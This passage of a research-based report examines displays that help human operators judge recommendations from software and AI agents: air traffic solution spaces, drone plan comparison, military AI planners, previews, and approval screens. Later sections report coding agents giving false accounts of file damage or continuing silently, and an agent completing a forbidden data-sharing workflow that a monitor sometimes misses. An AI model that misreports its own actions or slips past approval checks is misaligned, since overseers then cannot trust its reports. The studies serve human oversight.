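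The type of display had no significant effect overall. The ecological displays had a clear advantage only when operators were monitoring the plant before the first alarm and the procedures did not cover the coming problem. This pattern accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores after Lau and colleagues controlled for workload. They had also expected an advantage in dealing with such problems after the alarm, but did not find one.

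The one positive result came in the case most important to the theory, since these displays are meant to reveal a broken relation that nobody predicted. It also comes close to Woods and Sarter's test for observability, which is whether a display helps people notice what they were not looking for. But there were only six operators, and each faced just one scenario of each kind per display, so a few unusual performances could have produced the result. The expert also scored the crews while watching them, and so presumably knew which display they had.

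Burns and colleagues (2008) also found that the ecological displays improved the same crews' understanding of the plant's state only when procedures did not apply. *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Kwok, 2007), a thesis from the same research programme, found that operators did about as well on three measures of awareness with the unfamiliar ecological displays as with traditional ones. The operators had received about seven hours of training, and Kwok expected improvement with more.

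No participant in these experiments had to accept or reject a machine's advice. It is therefore an inference that a display that helps people control a plant should also help them judge advice about controlling it. In 2003 *Supporting System-Centered View of Operators Through Ecological Interface Design* noted only limited evidence that such displays improved people's work with automation.

### Deriving a solution-space display

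An air traffic control display can show all the possible actions in one picture, along with the one the software recommends. The idea goes back to Gibson's "field of safe travel", the region ahead of a car through which the driver can steer without hitting anything. A driver sees this field through the windscreen. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, describe their displays for pilots and controllers as attempts to make a similar field visible where the view outside is not enough.

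Suppose a controller must keep two aircraft at the same altitude at least $R = 5$ nautical miles apart, and they are now $d = 20$ miles apart. The controller can give instructions to one of them, which has velocity $v$ (its speed and heading together). The other has velocity $u$. Seen from the other aircraft, the controlled one moves at the relative velocity

$$w = v - u$$

and travels in a straight line as long as neither changes course or speed. Let $\theta$ be the angle between this line and the direct line between the two aircraft. If $\theta$ is 90 degrees or more, they are not getting closer. Otherwise, trigonometry gives their closest distance as $d \sin\theta$. This must be at least $R$, so

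$$\theta \geq \arcsin\frac{R}{d} = \arcsin\frac{5}{20} \approx 14.5^\circ$$

The unsafe relative velocities therefore form a cone extending 14.5 degrees to each side of the direct line, and the cone appears as a wedge on a flat display.

A controller gives instructions about an aircraft's own speed and heading, not its relative velocity. Since $v = w + u$, adding the other aircraft's velocity $u$ to every point in the wedge makes the wedge show which speeds and headings are unsafe for the controlled aircraft. The wedge keeps its shape and direction, but its tip moves from the centre of the picture to the point that represents $u$. Direction from the centre now represents the controlled aircraft's heading, and distance from the centre represents its speed. Two circles mark the slowest and fastest speeds it can fly. The area between the circles and outside the wedge is the solution space, which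 contains all the combinations of speed and heading that keep the two aircraft apart. Each additional aircraft adds another wedge.

### Judging a recommended heading

Suppose the controlled aircraft is flying north at 400 knots, and the other is 20 miles to the north-east, flying west at the same speed. The controlled aircraft's relative velocity points straight at the other aircraft, so the two will collide in about two minutes. On the picture, the point for the controlled aircraft's present velocity is in the middle of the wedge.

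In this arrangement, turning the aircraft by some angle turns its relative velocity by half as much, so the aircraft must turn at least 29 degrees to either side to get out of the wedge. Changing speed alone would not work, because on its present heading the aircraft would have to slow to below about 236 knots or fly faster than about 678, and both are well outside the range of an airliner at cruising altitude. The controller can see that a speed change is not enough without doing arithmetic, because the wedge covers the whole band between the two circles due north.

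If software recommends a right turn to a heading of 35 degrees, the display can mark it as a point on the same picture. The point lies just outside the wedge, and the aircraft would pass about six miles apart. The controller can also see that a turn of 30 degrees would barely be enough, and that a left turn of 35 degrees would give the same separation. If the software recommends 20 degrees instead, the aircraft would pass about three and a half miles apart, and the controller can see the mistake immediately because the point lies inside the wedge. With only a list of positions and speeds, the controller would have to repeat the calculation for the recommended heading and for every alternative.

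If a third aircraft's wedge covers headings from 30 to 60 degrees at that speed, the right turn to 35 degrees still avoids the first conflict but creates a second. The left turn avoids both.

The picture also shows that waiting makes the necessary turn larger. If nobody acts until the first two aircraft are ten miles apart, the wedge extends 30 degrees to each side and the necessary turn grows to 60 degrees.

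A simple version of this display has several limits. It assumes that aircraft turn instantly and then fly straight, so a heading near the edge of the wedge may be unsafe in practice. It does not show how soon a conflict will occur. It leaves out storms, climbing and descending traffic, and the flight's destination unless the designer adds them. If a radar position is wrong, the display and the recommendation may both be wrong.

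Designers have drawn other limits in a similar way. Van Paassen and colleagues describe a display for planning a whole flight that marks where a pilot can move a waypoint (a point on the route) and still arrive on time. Another display draws the steepest climb an aircraft can sustain against the terrain ahead, so the pilot can see whether it will clear a ridge. Climbing over a ridge takes seconds, so the display has to allow for the time the aircraft needs to pull up. Over a flight of several hours, that delay is negligible but fuel matters. In 2018 nobody had designed an integrated display that supported work over several time spans at once, so a heading that looked good for the next five minutes might still have been a poor choice for the flight.

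### Objections to the method

Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek (2015) acknowledge in *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* that attempts to apply the method, including many of their own, had led to several usability concerns and misconceptions. Four objections matter most for displays meant to help people judge recommendations: the effort the analysis requires, clutter, the need for training, and the lack of physical laws in many kinds of work. The method's founding papers and later practice partly answer these objections.

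A work domain analysis takes a lot of effort, and designers must repeat it for each new domain. Vicente and Rasmussen offer principles rather than a "design cookbook" because demands differ between domains. Their water tanks needed only a small hierarchy, but the nuclear project covered just one side of one plant. The effort is easiest to justify where an unforeseen event could be catastrophic. Designers do not always carry out the full method. *Ecological interface design two decades on*, a review of the method's applications since 1992, found that they varied in how they used its two main components, which makes it harder to tell what a successful "ecological" display shows about the method.

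The analysis may also miss something. In the shoe-tying example, a meter for tension in the laces would reveal a break, but a designer who had not thought of breakage would leave the meter out. Vicente and Rasmussen admit that operators have to trust the designer's choice of what to display. They respond that mass and energy are conserved even during a fault, so a display based on such laws gives operators useful information even when the fault is new. They also argue that designers should check a display's contents by analysis and use experiments only to test its visual form. This seems too strong, because operators in a realistic trial may well need something that the analysis left out, and it would be useful to learn this before the plant opens.

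Adding laws and functions to a screen that already shows equipment can crowd it. Vicente and Rasmussen reply that a complicated process needs complicated control, and that if the display hides the complexity, the designer, the machine or the operator still has to deal with it. The hierarchy helps because operators can start with a few quantities at the top and check details only where something is wrong. This only partly answers the objection, because by their own account the method does not cover how to direct an operator's attention to whatever matters at the moment. In a solution-space display, heavy traffic could cover most of the picture with wedges. The controller would correctly see that few options remain, but might struggle to tell which aircraft causes which wedge.

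Beginners also need help to understand these displays. They would not guess what a wedge on a speed-and-heading plot means, and Vicente and Rasmussen designed their displays for experienced operators with rigorous training. They hoped that practice with visible constraints would teach people how the plant behaves, but said that operators would still need instruction, especially for faults they had never encountered. *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, a study of students learning air traffic control, treats the idea that such displays deepen understanding as a hypothesis to be tested against ordinary instruction. In aviation, instruments and pilot training are so standardised that, according to van Paassen and colleagues, a new display must at first be added to the old ones, which makes the clutter worse.

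Some designers prefer to start from what users do and want. In a thesis on submarine control rooms, Fay compared an ecological display with one designed by another method. The ecological display was better for working out where other vessels were relative to the submarine, but the other was better for other parts of the task. Fay concluded that the ecological approach improved on current designs, but that combining it with user-centred design might work better than either alone.

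The objection about physical laws is the hardest to answer. A designer can draw the law that water cannot appear from nowhere, but a hospital ward or a benefits office has no comparable law. Vicente and Rasmussen count purposes, company policies and legal rules as constraints along with laws of nature. The solution-space display already combines the two kinds, since it shows both the geometry of two moving aircraft and the five-mile separation, a rule that people chose and could change. A hospital's display could show the maximum dose of a drug or the number of free beds. But a doctor may have good reason to exceed a guideline, and two doctors may disagree about how much discomfort a longer life is worth. A designer who draws such a limit as a hard edge makes a judgment that was supposed to be the operator's.

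## How a display can compare recommended courses of action

A solution-space display can show an air traffic controller every option for speed and heading because two variables fit on a flat picture. Most recommended courses of action have too many parts to show this way. A plan for a drone might specify the aircraft, route, departure time and altitude, and no drawing could show all the combinations. Designers instead show a few candidate plans and what each would require and achieve.

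### Four plans for one task

Suppose planning software has found four ways for a drone to photograph a site. The figures are illustrative, and the points measure the photographs' value.

| Plan | Points | Minutes | Fuel used | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 70% | 40% |
| B | 90 | 12 | 40% | 10% |
| C | 60 | 8 | 20% | 5% |
| D | 85 | 15 | 50% | 20% |

The software maximises points, so it recommends plan A. If the screen shows only that recommendation, the operator can't see that plan B scores 10 fewer points but saves 8 minutes and 30% of a tank of fuel, and cuts the chance of detection from 40% to 10%. The operator may also have information that the software lacks, such as a later task that needs half a tank of fuel. That task would rule out plan A, which leaves only 30%, but not the other three plans, which leave at least half.

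One plan dominates another when it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Plan B is better than plan D on all four measures, so it dominates D, and nobody has a reason to choose D if those measures cover everything that matters. None of plans A, B and C dominates another, so choosing among them means trading one measure against another, and the right trade depends on the operator's goals.

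Software can make this trade itself if a designer gives it an exchange rate. Say it values each plan at

$$V = \text{points} - k \times \text{fuel}$$

where fuel is in percentage points and $k$ is the price of one of them. Plan A beats plan B when $100 - 70k > 90 - 40k$, which means $k < 1/3$. Plan B beats plan C when $k < 1.5$. The software therefore recommends A if fuel is cheap, B if its price is between a third of a point and one and a half points, and C if it is dearer still. It never recommends D. According to Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, planning algorithms for unmanned vehicles typically consider only the variables that designers identified at the start, with set weightings. Their alternative is to let the operator guide what the algorithm optimises.

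The recommendation also depends on what the measures mean. If the drone loses all its points when it is detected, the expected scores are 60 for A, 81 for B, 57 for C and 68 for D, and the software's first choice falls to third. If more tasks are waiting and time is short, expected points per minute are a better guide, and C scores slightly higher than B (7.1 against 6.75). An operator who sees only "plan A" can't tell what the software assumed about detection or whether it ranked the plans by total points or points per minute.

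### Tables, parallel coordinates and maps

A table gives exact values and makes a fixed limit easy to apply. An operator who needs half the fuel can read down one column and cross out plan A. Dominance is harder to find, because the operator has to pick out plans B and D and then compare them in each of the four columns. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from six with four plans to 28 with eight.

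A parallel-coordinates plot gives each measure its own vertical axis and draws each plan as a line that meets every axis at that plan's value. In the example, the designer should orient the axes so that higher is always better, which puts low fuel use at the top. Plan B's line then stays above plan D's across the whole plot. Plan A's line starts at the top of the points axis and drops to the bottom of the other three, while plan C's does the opposite.

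Crossings between neighbouring axes show trade-offs, and *How to Read Many-Objective Solution Sets in Parallel Coordinates* (Li, Zhen and Yao, 2017) treats the number of crossings as a sign of how strongly two objectives conflict. With the axes in the same order as the table's columns, five of the six pairs of lines cross between points and minutes (all except B and D), and none cross between the later axes. So points conflict with the other objectives, while the plans that save time also save fuel and avoid detection.

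A plot can mislead if it is poorly laid out. If the designer forgets to flip the axes, plan A's line runs along the top because it has the largest number in every column, so it looks like the best plan on every measure. Only the lines for B and D then cross, although they are the one pair with no trade-off between them. The order of the axes also matters, because a plot of four measures puts only three of the six possible pairs side by side, and a plot of ten puts only nine of 45. Li and colleagues also warn that a plot with many lines can become too cluttered to read.

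Experiments have not found one best format. *A Multi-task Comparative Study on Scatter Plots and Parallel Coordinates Plots* found tables better for looking up values, but parallel coordinates generally better for three other tasks. Choosing an option is a different task from answering questions about a chart. In *Conceptual and Methodological Issues in Evaluating Multidimensional Visualizations for Decision Support*, participants chose holiday packages using tables, parallel coordinates and grids of scatter plots. Their choices matched their stated preferences about equally well with each format, and tables were faster. In *Improving Visualization Design for Effective Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Dy, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) compared parallel coordinates with three other kinds of chart and found no strong advantage in accuracy for any of them. Their results also suggest a limit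 to how many measures people take into account, so adding a tenth axis may not help.

A map shows where the drone would go, which a table or parallel-coordinates plot does not. The operator might see that plan A has a 40% chance of detection because it passes close to a radar station, and consider moving the route. The map might also show that B and C cross the same mountain pass, while D goes round by the coast. Fog in the pass would rule out B and C, and D would then be the only remaining plan that leaves enough fuel, even though it is dominated on the four measures. A map shows fuel and points poorly, so the operator needs the scores alongside it, ideally with each plan in the same colour on both.

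### Experiments with one plan or several

Behymer, Ruff and colleagues (2019) tested how many plans a display should show. Participants had a fixed time to earn as many points as possible by choosing plans for a series of tasks. Each task had eight possible plans, scored on points, time, fuel and detection. One display showed only the plan with the most points, and another showed the four plans with the most points. A third showed the best plan on each of the four measures, and the last showed all eight plans. The single-plan display was significantly less effective than the other three, both in participants' performance and in their opinions.

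The test found no clear winner among the other three, but a rule for choosing which plans to display can still leave out a good one. In the drone example, showing only the best plan on each measure would leave A and C, because C is best on time, fuel and detection. This would omit Plan B, which is second on everything. Showing the three highest-scoring plans would include B but waste a place on D.

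Two features of the test may have narrowed the differences between displays. Participants could look up the details of all eight plans for as long as they liked, whichever display they had, and the plans were so evenly balanced that no task had an obvious best answer. In a follow-up, twelve employees at a US Air Force base had 30 seconds for each choice. A software agent ranked the plans using either all four measures or all but detection, and participants knew which agent they had. A parallel-coordinates plot showed the top plan, the top four or all eight.

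Participants chose fastest with four plans, about three seconds faster than with eight, and slowest with one. When given a single recommendation, they hovered over the chart to look up the plans it left out, and they rated the work as harder. The display had a very large effect on speed (a partial eta squared of 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1). Its effect on points was less certain. With the agent that ignored detection, participants scored 1.35 standard deviations lower with one plan than with four, but with so few people the difference only just reached significance.

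With the agent that considered everything, participants suffered more detections when the display showed eight plans than when it showed one or four, possibly because of clutter. Seven of the twelve participants preferred seeing four plans, and four preferred eight. When they could switch freely, they tended to choose four plans with the more thorough agent and eight with the less thorough one, which is a sensible way to compensate for an agent with a known gap.

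Participants' choices matched the agent's first recommendation only 35% of the time, and several said they trusted neither agent. Besides knowing which measures an agent considered, they wanted to know how much weight it gave each one and what thresholds it applied. The tasks had no real context or consequences, though, and someone doing several jobs at once might be more willing to take a single recommendation on trust.

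### After the operator approves a plan

A plan's figures start to go out of date once it is under way. If the wind changes and plan B will now take 18 minutes, the operator may want to reconsider. *Visualization Methods for Communicating Unmanned Vehicle Plan Status* (Behymer, Ruff and colleagues, 2015) compared two charts for showing such deviations from a plan. Both used colour to mark each measure as normal, slightly off or badly off. The pie chart showed a measure's priority by the size of its slice, and the bar chart by the width of its bar.

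Twelve Air Force base employees each answered 192 questions, such as which measure was in a given state. They answered 97% correctly overall and were significantly faster with the bars. Earlier research on perception would predict this, since people judge lengths better than angles. Questions about relative priority took longest, and answers were generally slower with seven measures than with three. Participants only read a chart and made no decision about the plan.

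A separate bar chart for each candidate plan would take up too much of the screen, so the Air Force Research Laboratory designed a Plan Comparison Chart for IMPACT, a system for controlling several unmanned vehicles at once. The chart resembles a parallel-coordinates plot, but the most important measure comes first and has the widest column, and dashed lines mark warning levels. For example, a line at 50% fuel would let a drone operator see immediately that a plan fails the fuel requirement and is unusable.

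### Seeing the situation as well as the scores

Every score on a comparison display comes from the planner's model of the world, so if the model is wrong, an operator who studies the scores carefully may still not notice. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested two ways to help people judge a recommended plan: making them work through its scores, and showing them the situation first.

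In an experiment with two phases of 90 people, participants decided whether a probe should follow a proposed path down to the surface of Mars. They saw six charts (figures of merit) of things like speed, heating and confidence in the landing, with safe, risky and dangerous zones shaded. Half only viewed the charts, while the others also rated each one "Good", "Bad" or "Maybe". Before this, some participants saw three screens about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry, some saw the screens and answered questions about them, and some saw no screens. Each person judged ten landings, making an initial decision, learning what the AI recommended, and then making a final decision.

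In the first phase, the AI was always right. People who had seen information about the situation initially agreed with it in roughly 80% to 95% of cases, significantly more often than people who had not, who agreed in roughly 60% to 85%. Rating the charts made no significant difference. In the second phase, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather. Information about the situation now made people significantly less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, although they still did so in about 40% of those cases. Rating the charts still had no significant effect, and it tended to make the work more demanding and frustrating.

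The result suggests that more interaction with a plan's scores doesn't necessarily lead to better judgment. But the participants were novices, and the researchers had designed the AI's errors so that novices could detect them. The screens that helped also showed the weather, which caused the failures. In real work, a designer would have to choose which facts about the situation to show without knowing where the planner will fail. Each participant also judged one plan at a time, so the experiment didn't test whether rating would help someone choose among several.

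### How many plans, and how different

Software can produce far more plans than anyone can compare. In DASH 2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, according to the service's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. That is about 300 per problem, so an operator who spent ten seconds on each plan would need 50 minutes to look at the plans for just one problem.

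The obvious first step is to remove dominated plans, but this removes fewer plans as the number of measures grows. If the measures are unrelated, the chance that one of two random plans dominates the other is $1/2^{m-1}$ for $m$ measures, which is one in two for two measures, one in eight for four and one in 512 for ten. In practice, measures often rise and fall together, as the drone's fuel and time do, so more plans are dominated than these odds imply.

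A dominated plan that stays on the screen can also bias the choice. People choosing between two good options lean towards the one that clearly beats a third, a bias psychologists call the attraction effect. Showing plan D could therefore push operators from A or C towards B, although D has no bearing on which of those plans is best. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (Dimara, Bezerianos and Dragicevic, 2017) partly reproduced the effect with tables of three options and found similar effects with scatter plots, including plots of larger sets. *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations*, a later paper by Dimara, Bailly and colleagues, found that changing the design of the display could reduce the effect. Hiding dominated plans would avoid the problem, but operators need a way to call them back, because a plan like D may have an advantage that the scores leave out.

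*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends a short list of diverse options whose differences are easy to see. It also suggests that designers might preselect the most likely option so that people can act without reading the rest. This is convenient in an ordinary app, but for an operator who must judge a risky plan, it brings back most of the problems of a single recommendation. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models list size as part of a trade-off in which users can put effort into telling the system what they want or rely on the recommended set to contain it.

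To get plans that differ substantially, a designer can have the software find the highest-scoring plan, then the plan most unlike it whose score is still close enough to the best. If the drone's operator will accept 85 points or more, B and D qualify, and B differs more from A in time, fuel and detection. If 60 points is enough, C is the most different. Rerunning the planner with different weights is simpler but can miss good compromises. For example, a fifth plan worth 70 points and using 30% of the fuel would not be dominated on those two measures, yet no value of $k$ in the earlier formula would select it.

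The software also needs a suitable definition of "different". Two plans with different scores may follow the same route at different speeds, and a closed road would stop both. Comparing plans by route, vehicles or timing, rather than by score, makes it more likely that the operator will have a workable alternative if one plan fails. A single plan that branches depending on events poses a similar problem because it can unfold in many ways. *Communicating Branching Plans for Human-Agent Decision Making* describes software that selects a small, varied set of these possibilities and draws them.

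### AI-generated courses of action in 2025 and 2026

The same Air Force experiments show how quickly AI can fill a comparison display. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that in DASH 2, AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather. A plan like this could have excellent scores for time and fuel, and a table would not show the fault unless the software had checked the sensor.

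DASH 3, held later that year, produced better plans. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the best tool's courses of action were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, against 48% for human planners, who took about 19 minutes. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the company behind that tool had cleaned up the data and translated the written briefing material for it beforehand. The same article explains that the human planners were under deliberate stress and working outside their normal training. Organisers also added weather effects by hand. If the tool's errors were independent, a display of ten plans would still contain at least one invalid plan about a quarter of the time.

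Armed forces are already moving towards tools that compare courses of action. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, turns intelligence and operational data into options for commanders within seconds, according to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*. In July the US Army tried out COA-GPT, which generates and compares courses of action and lets leaders express their intent by drawing on a shared map. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, the DVIDS announcement, gives no figures for how well COA-GPT's plans worked.

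An AI planner's omissions may be a bigger problem for the operator than its errors. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in which military planners define the problem before anyone proposes a course of action. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief, which another model graded against requirements written by experts. The best model got 62% of the items right. Across the models, briefs met 58% of the requirements stated outright in a document, but only 33% of those that called for inference. Six in ten of the missed requirements were plain omissions, and fewer than one in fifty involved incorrect or unsupported content.

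The benchmark has no human-written briefs for comparison, so it can't show whether a human staff would leave out less. But its results suggest a weakness in any display that compares plans only on the planner's own measures. If the software overlooks the drone's later task, the display will have no column for the fuel that task needs. The comparison will then favour the wrong plan, even though all four plans' scores are accurate.

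### Organising the comparison around goals

In *Navigating Team Cognition*, Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023) propose a display called Goal Terrain that would show each of the team's goals with its sub-goals, resources, limits and dependence on other goals. It would also show the expectations behind the plan, such as the weather forecast. As events unfolded, the software would compare them with these expectations and update the estimated chance of reaching each goal. If the plan ran into trouble, the software would suggest alternatives, showing how each would change the projected outcome before giving the details.

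In one example, a convoy is due to travel along a busy road where someone has reported a suspicious package. A soldier, two ground robots and a drone must clear the road before the convoy arrives. The drone can look for a remote detonator or watch for an ambush, but not both. If the team finds several packages instead of one, the display would show the risk to the convoy's arrival time and offer choices such as bringing in more resources, slowing the convoy or diverting it.

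A display like this would suit the photography drone because it would show the drone's later task as a goal and show that plan A makes that goal unachievable. Someone would still have to enter that task into the software. Carraway and colleagues provide a rough concept drawing and leave building and testing the display to future work.

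## Trying out an action before approving it

A comparison display shows plans the software has already finished. An operator may also want to change an action and see what would happen, without affecting the real work. In tools that allow this, someone proposes an action, a model predicts its effects, and the screen shows the predicted state beside the present one. The operator then alters the action and tries again, carries it out, or discards it.

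In the earlier water tank example, software recommends letting in cold water to raise the level. The screen shows the predicted temperature, 37.3 °C, next to the current 40. The operator adds a second step, running the heater at an extra 10 kilowatts for two minutes. The model now predicts a temperature just under 40, so the operator approves both steps. No valve moves before this approval. The operator can find the cooling side effect without knowing any physics, but only because the model includes the energy balance.

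### Predictor displays

A predictor display updates its forecast continuously. In process control, it can draw the expected temperature or level as a continuation of the recorded trend, so an operator can see ten minutes in advance that a tank is heading for an overflow. This helps most when effects are slow to appear, because an operator who can't yet see the result of one adjustment may make another.

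Remote driving has a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. The driver sees the road through a delayed video link, and a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second. A predictor display marks where the car should be by now. Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025), in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, describe an earlier simulator study by Brudnak in which a half-second delay cut drivers' speed by 30% and increased their deviation from the path by 148%. With the same delay, adding the predictor raised speed by 29% and reduced deviation by 35%. Compared with driving without a delay, drivers using the predictor therefore reached about 90% of the speed and strayed about 1.6 times as far from the path.

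In their own experiment, 29 students drove through a simulated city with a 50-millisecond delay, a 150-millisecond delay, and a 150-millisecond delay with a predictor. The predictor made no significant difference, but neither did the longer delay, so the predictor had little to correct. It also assumed that the car would keep its current speed and direction, which left out any steering or braking that had not yet taken effect.

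### What-if probes in air traffic control

An air traffic controller's clearance, such as permission to climb, is hard to take back once the pilot has started to follow it. A what-if probe lets the controller test a clearance before issuing it. SKYbrary's *Probe (What-if) Controller Tool* (2025) describes how the controller enters the change as usual but chooses "probe" instead of "execute", for example with the other mouse button. The software creates a temporary trajectory and checks it for conflicts with other aircraft. The controller sees the actual and hypothetical situations together and can confirm or reject the change with one click.

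Controllers could already enter a new altitude, look for a conflict warning and then restore the old altitude. This did not show the two situations side by side, and a route change took longer to undo.

The probe can take a few seconds, which may be too long for someone switching quickly between tasks, and it requires an extra input each time. If the present route has several conflicts and the proposed one has several others, the screen may become too cluttered to read. Some versions can test only altitude changes.

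A what-if probe also tests only the actions a controller thinks to try. "What-else" tools check alternatives without being asked, which makes them closer to a solution-space display. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced Conflict Detection and Resolution Support Tools Ease Complex Traffic Management Tasks* reports that situational awareness improved in European trials of a set of tools that included both kinds, and it describes the what-else tool as especially important in dense traffic. Controllers had the whole set, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of probing.

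### Dry runs and staged changes

Software engineers do the same with a dry run, in which a program lists what it would do without doing it. The file-copying program rsync can list the files it would copy or delete, and Terraform, a tool for setting up servers, lists what it would create, change or destroy before it asks for approval. A "diff" shows the lines that an edit would add to or remove from a text.

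A dry run works only if the program's author has provided one, and many scripts have none. The alternative is to run the actual command but hold back its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, a filesystem that does this for coding agents, which are programs in which a language model writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. YoloFS stores every change separately and leaves the original files alone until the user commits or aborts the changes. After each command, the agent also gets a list of what changed and can return to an earlier state.

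The test of YoloFS used 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three it accepted the changes as normal, including one case where a script copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to review, but no people took part, so the test didn't measure whether users would have spotted the damage. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short.

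### Approving a command or approving its effects

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most agents stop and ask permission instead of staging their changes. The request usually shows a raw command on a single line. Diffs are common for file edits but not for commands.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of "cargo build", an ordinary command for compiling a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the command may also read the user's private login key and change the settings that run whenever a terminal opens. A prompt that shows only the command reveals neither effect. A preview of effects would list the changed settings file, and a separate prompt could let the user allow or deny access to the key.

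Magentic-UI, a research prototype for supervising web agents, asks users to approve both a plan and individual actions (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The user first edits and accepts the plan, which is written in plain language. During the work, the system asks before taking any action that is always irreversible, proceeds with those that never are, and has a language model decide whether to ask about those that might be. In a study with 12 users, participants often edited the plans to add their own preferences. But the action prompts offered only approval or refusal, and four participants wanted a third option that would let them change what happened next, which is the "alter" step of the loop. The plan also lists what the agent will do but doesn't show what will result.

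### An experiment with four approval screens

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the approval screen matters. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

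They divided 80 volunteers among four screens. Each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
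| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor, but not whether this was allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further improvement from stating the consequence was 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening, so stating the consequence may have had no effect. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

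Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse at work, where unsafe requests are much rarer than one in two and people have less reason to expect them.

### Effects that a preview leaves out or nobody can undo

In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024) worked with 12 specialists to classify the effects of actions in phone apps. They found that "reversible" covers several situations. Someone can switch off dark mode at any time but may have only two minutes to retract a message. An order is simple to cancel before the shop sends the goods, but afterwards the customer has to return them. Undoing an action can also leave traces, such as a confirmation email or an entry in a document's history.

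The following table applies these distinctions, together with those of Zhong and colleagues, to actions that an agent might propose.

| Action | What a preview can show | What it leaves out | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | The exact lines that will change | Effects on programs that use the file | Yes, if the system keeps the old version |
| Run an unfamiliar script | Changed files, if the system stages them | Effects on outside services | Only the staged part |
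| Read a password or key | Which file the agent wants to open | Where the secret may go next | No |
| Send an email | The text, attachments and recipient | What the recipient will do | Rarely |
| Place an order | The goods, price and address | Whether the goods will suit the user | Often, but only for a time |
| Turn off a garden sprinkler remotely | The command | Whether the valve really closes | Yes, but water already used is gone |

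A prompt could include the last column. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. But that label may be hard to write. When Zhang and colleagues had trained annotators classify actions by reversibility, the first two agreed only 55.5% of the time. The language models they tested were also unreliable on the subtler kinds of impact and tended to overestimate how serious an action was, which would mean more prompts in a real product.

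Users especially want to preview actions they can't undo. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all participants disliked that the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. But previewing every step of a long task in advance may be impossible, because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, an agent can't preview a hotel booking before it has searched for a hotel.

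### When the prediction is wrong

A preview is a weak check if it comes from the model that produced the recommendation. Suppose a flight-planning system has the wrong weight for an aircraft and recommends a climb that the aircraft is too heavy to make. A preview that uses the same weight will show the climb succeeding. The operator may then take the preview as confirmation, although it contains the same error as the recommendation.

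An agent's description of its own actions can also be unreliable. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in another 11%. These are reports of failures, so they don't show how often agents fail, but they are a good reason to generate a preview from the filesystem instead of relying on the agent's description.

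Hossain and colleagues also used a separate monitor, which recorded the agent's actions and traced the source of each file's contents. In a test, it detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. The people in their experiment saw only correct statements. A missed violation would make the screen look safe, and nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice the miss.

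Predictions also get worse the further ahead they extend. If an aircraft flies 15 knots faster than the software assumes, the error in its predicted position grows by one nautical mile every four minutes. After 20 minutes the error is five miles, the same as the separation the controller has to maintain. SKYbrary therefore advises against relying on a probe when a mile or two would decide whether aircraft are safe. Conventional conflict detection makes this error harder to see because it calculates a single path for each aircraft and ignores the uncertainty, as Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy note in *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*. A widening band around the path would show the uncertainty, but in dense traffic the bands would soon overlap and suggest conflicts everywhere.

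### Prompts that people stop reading

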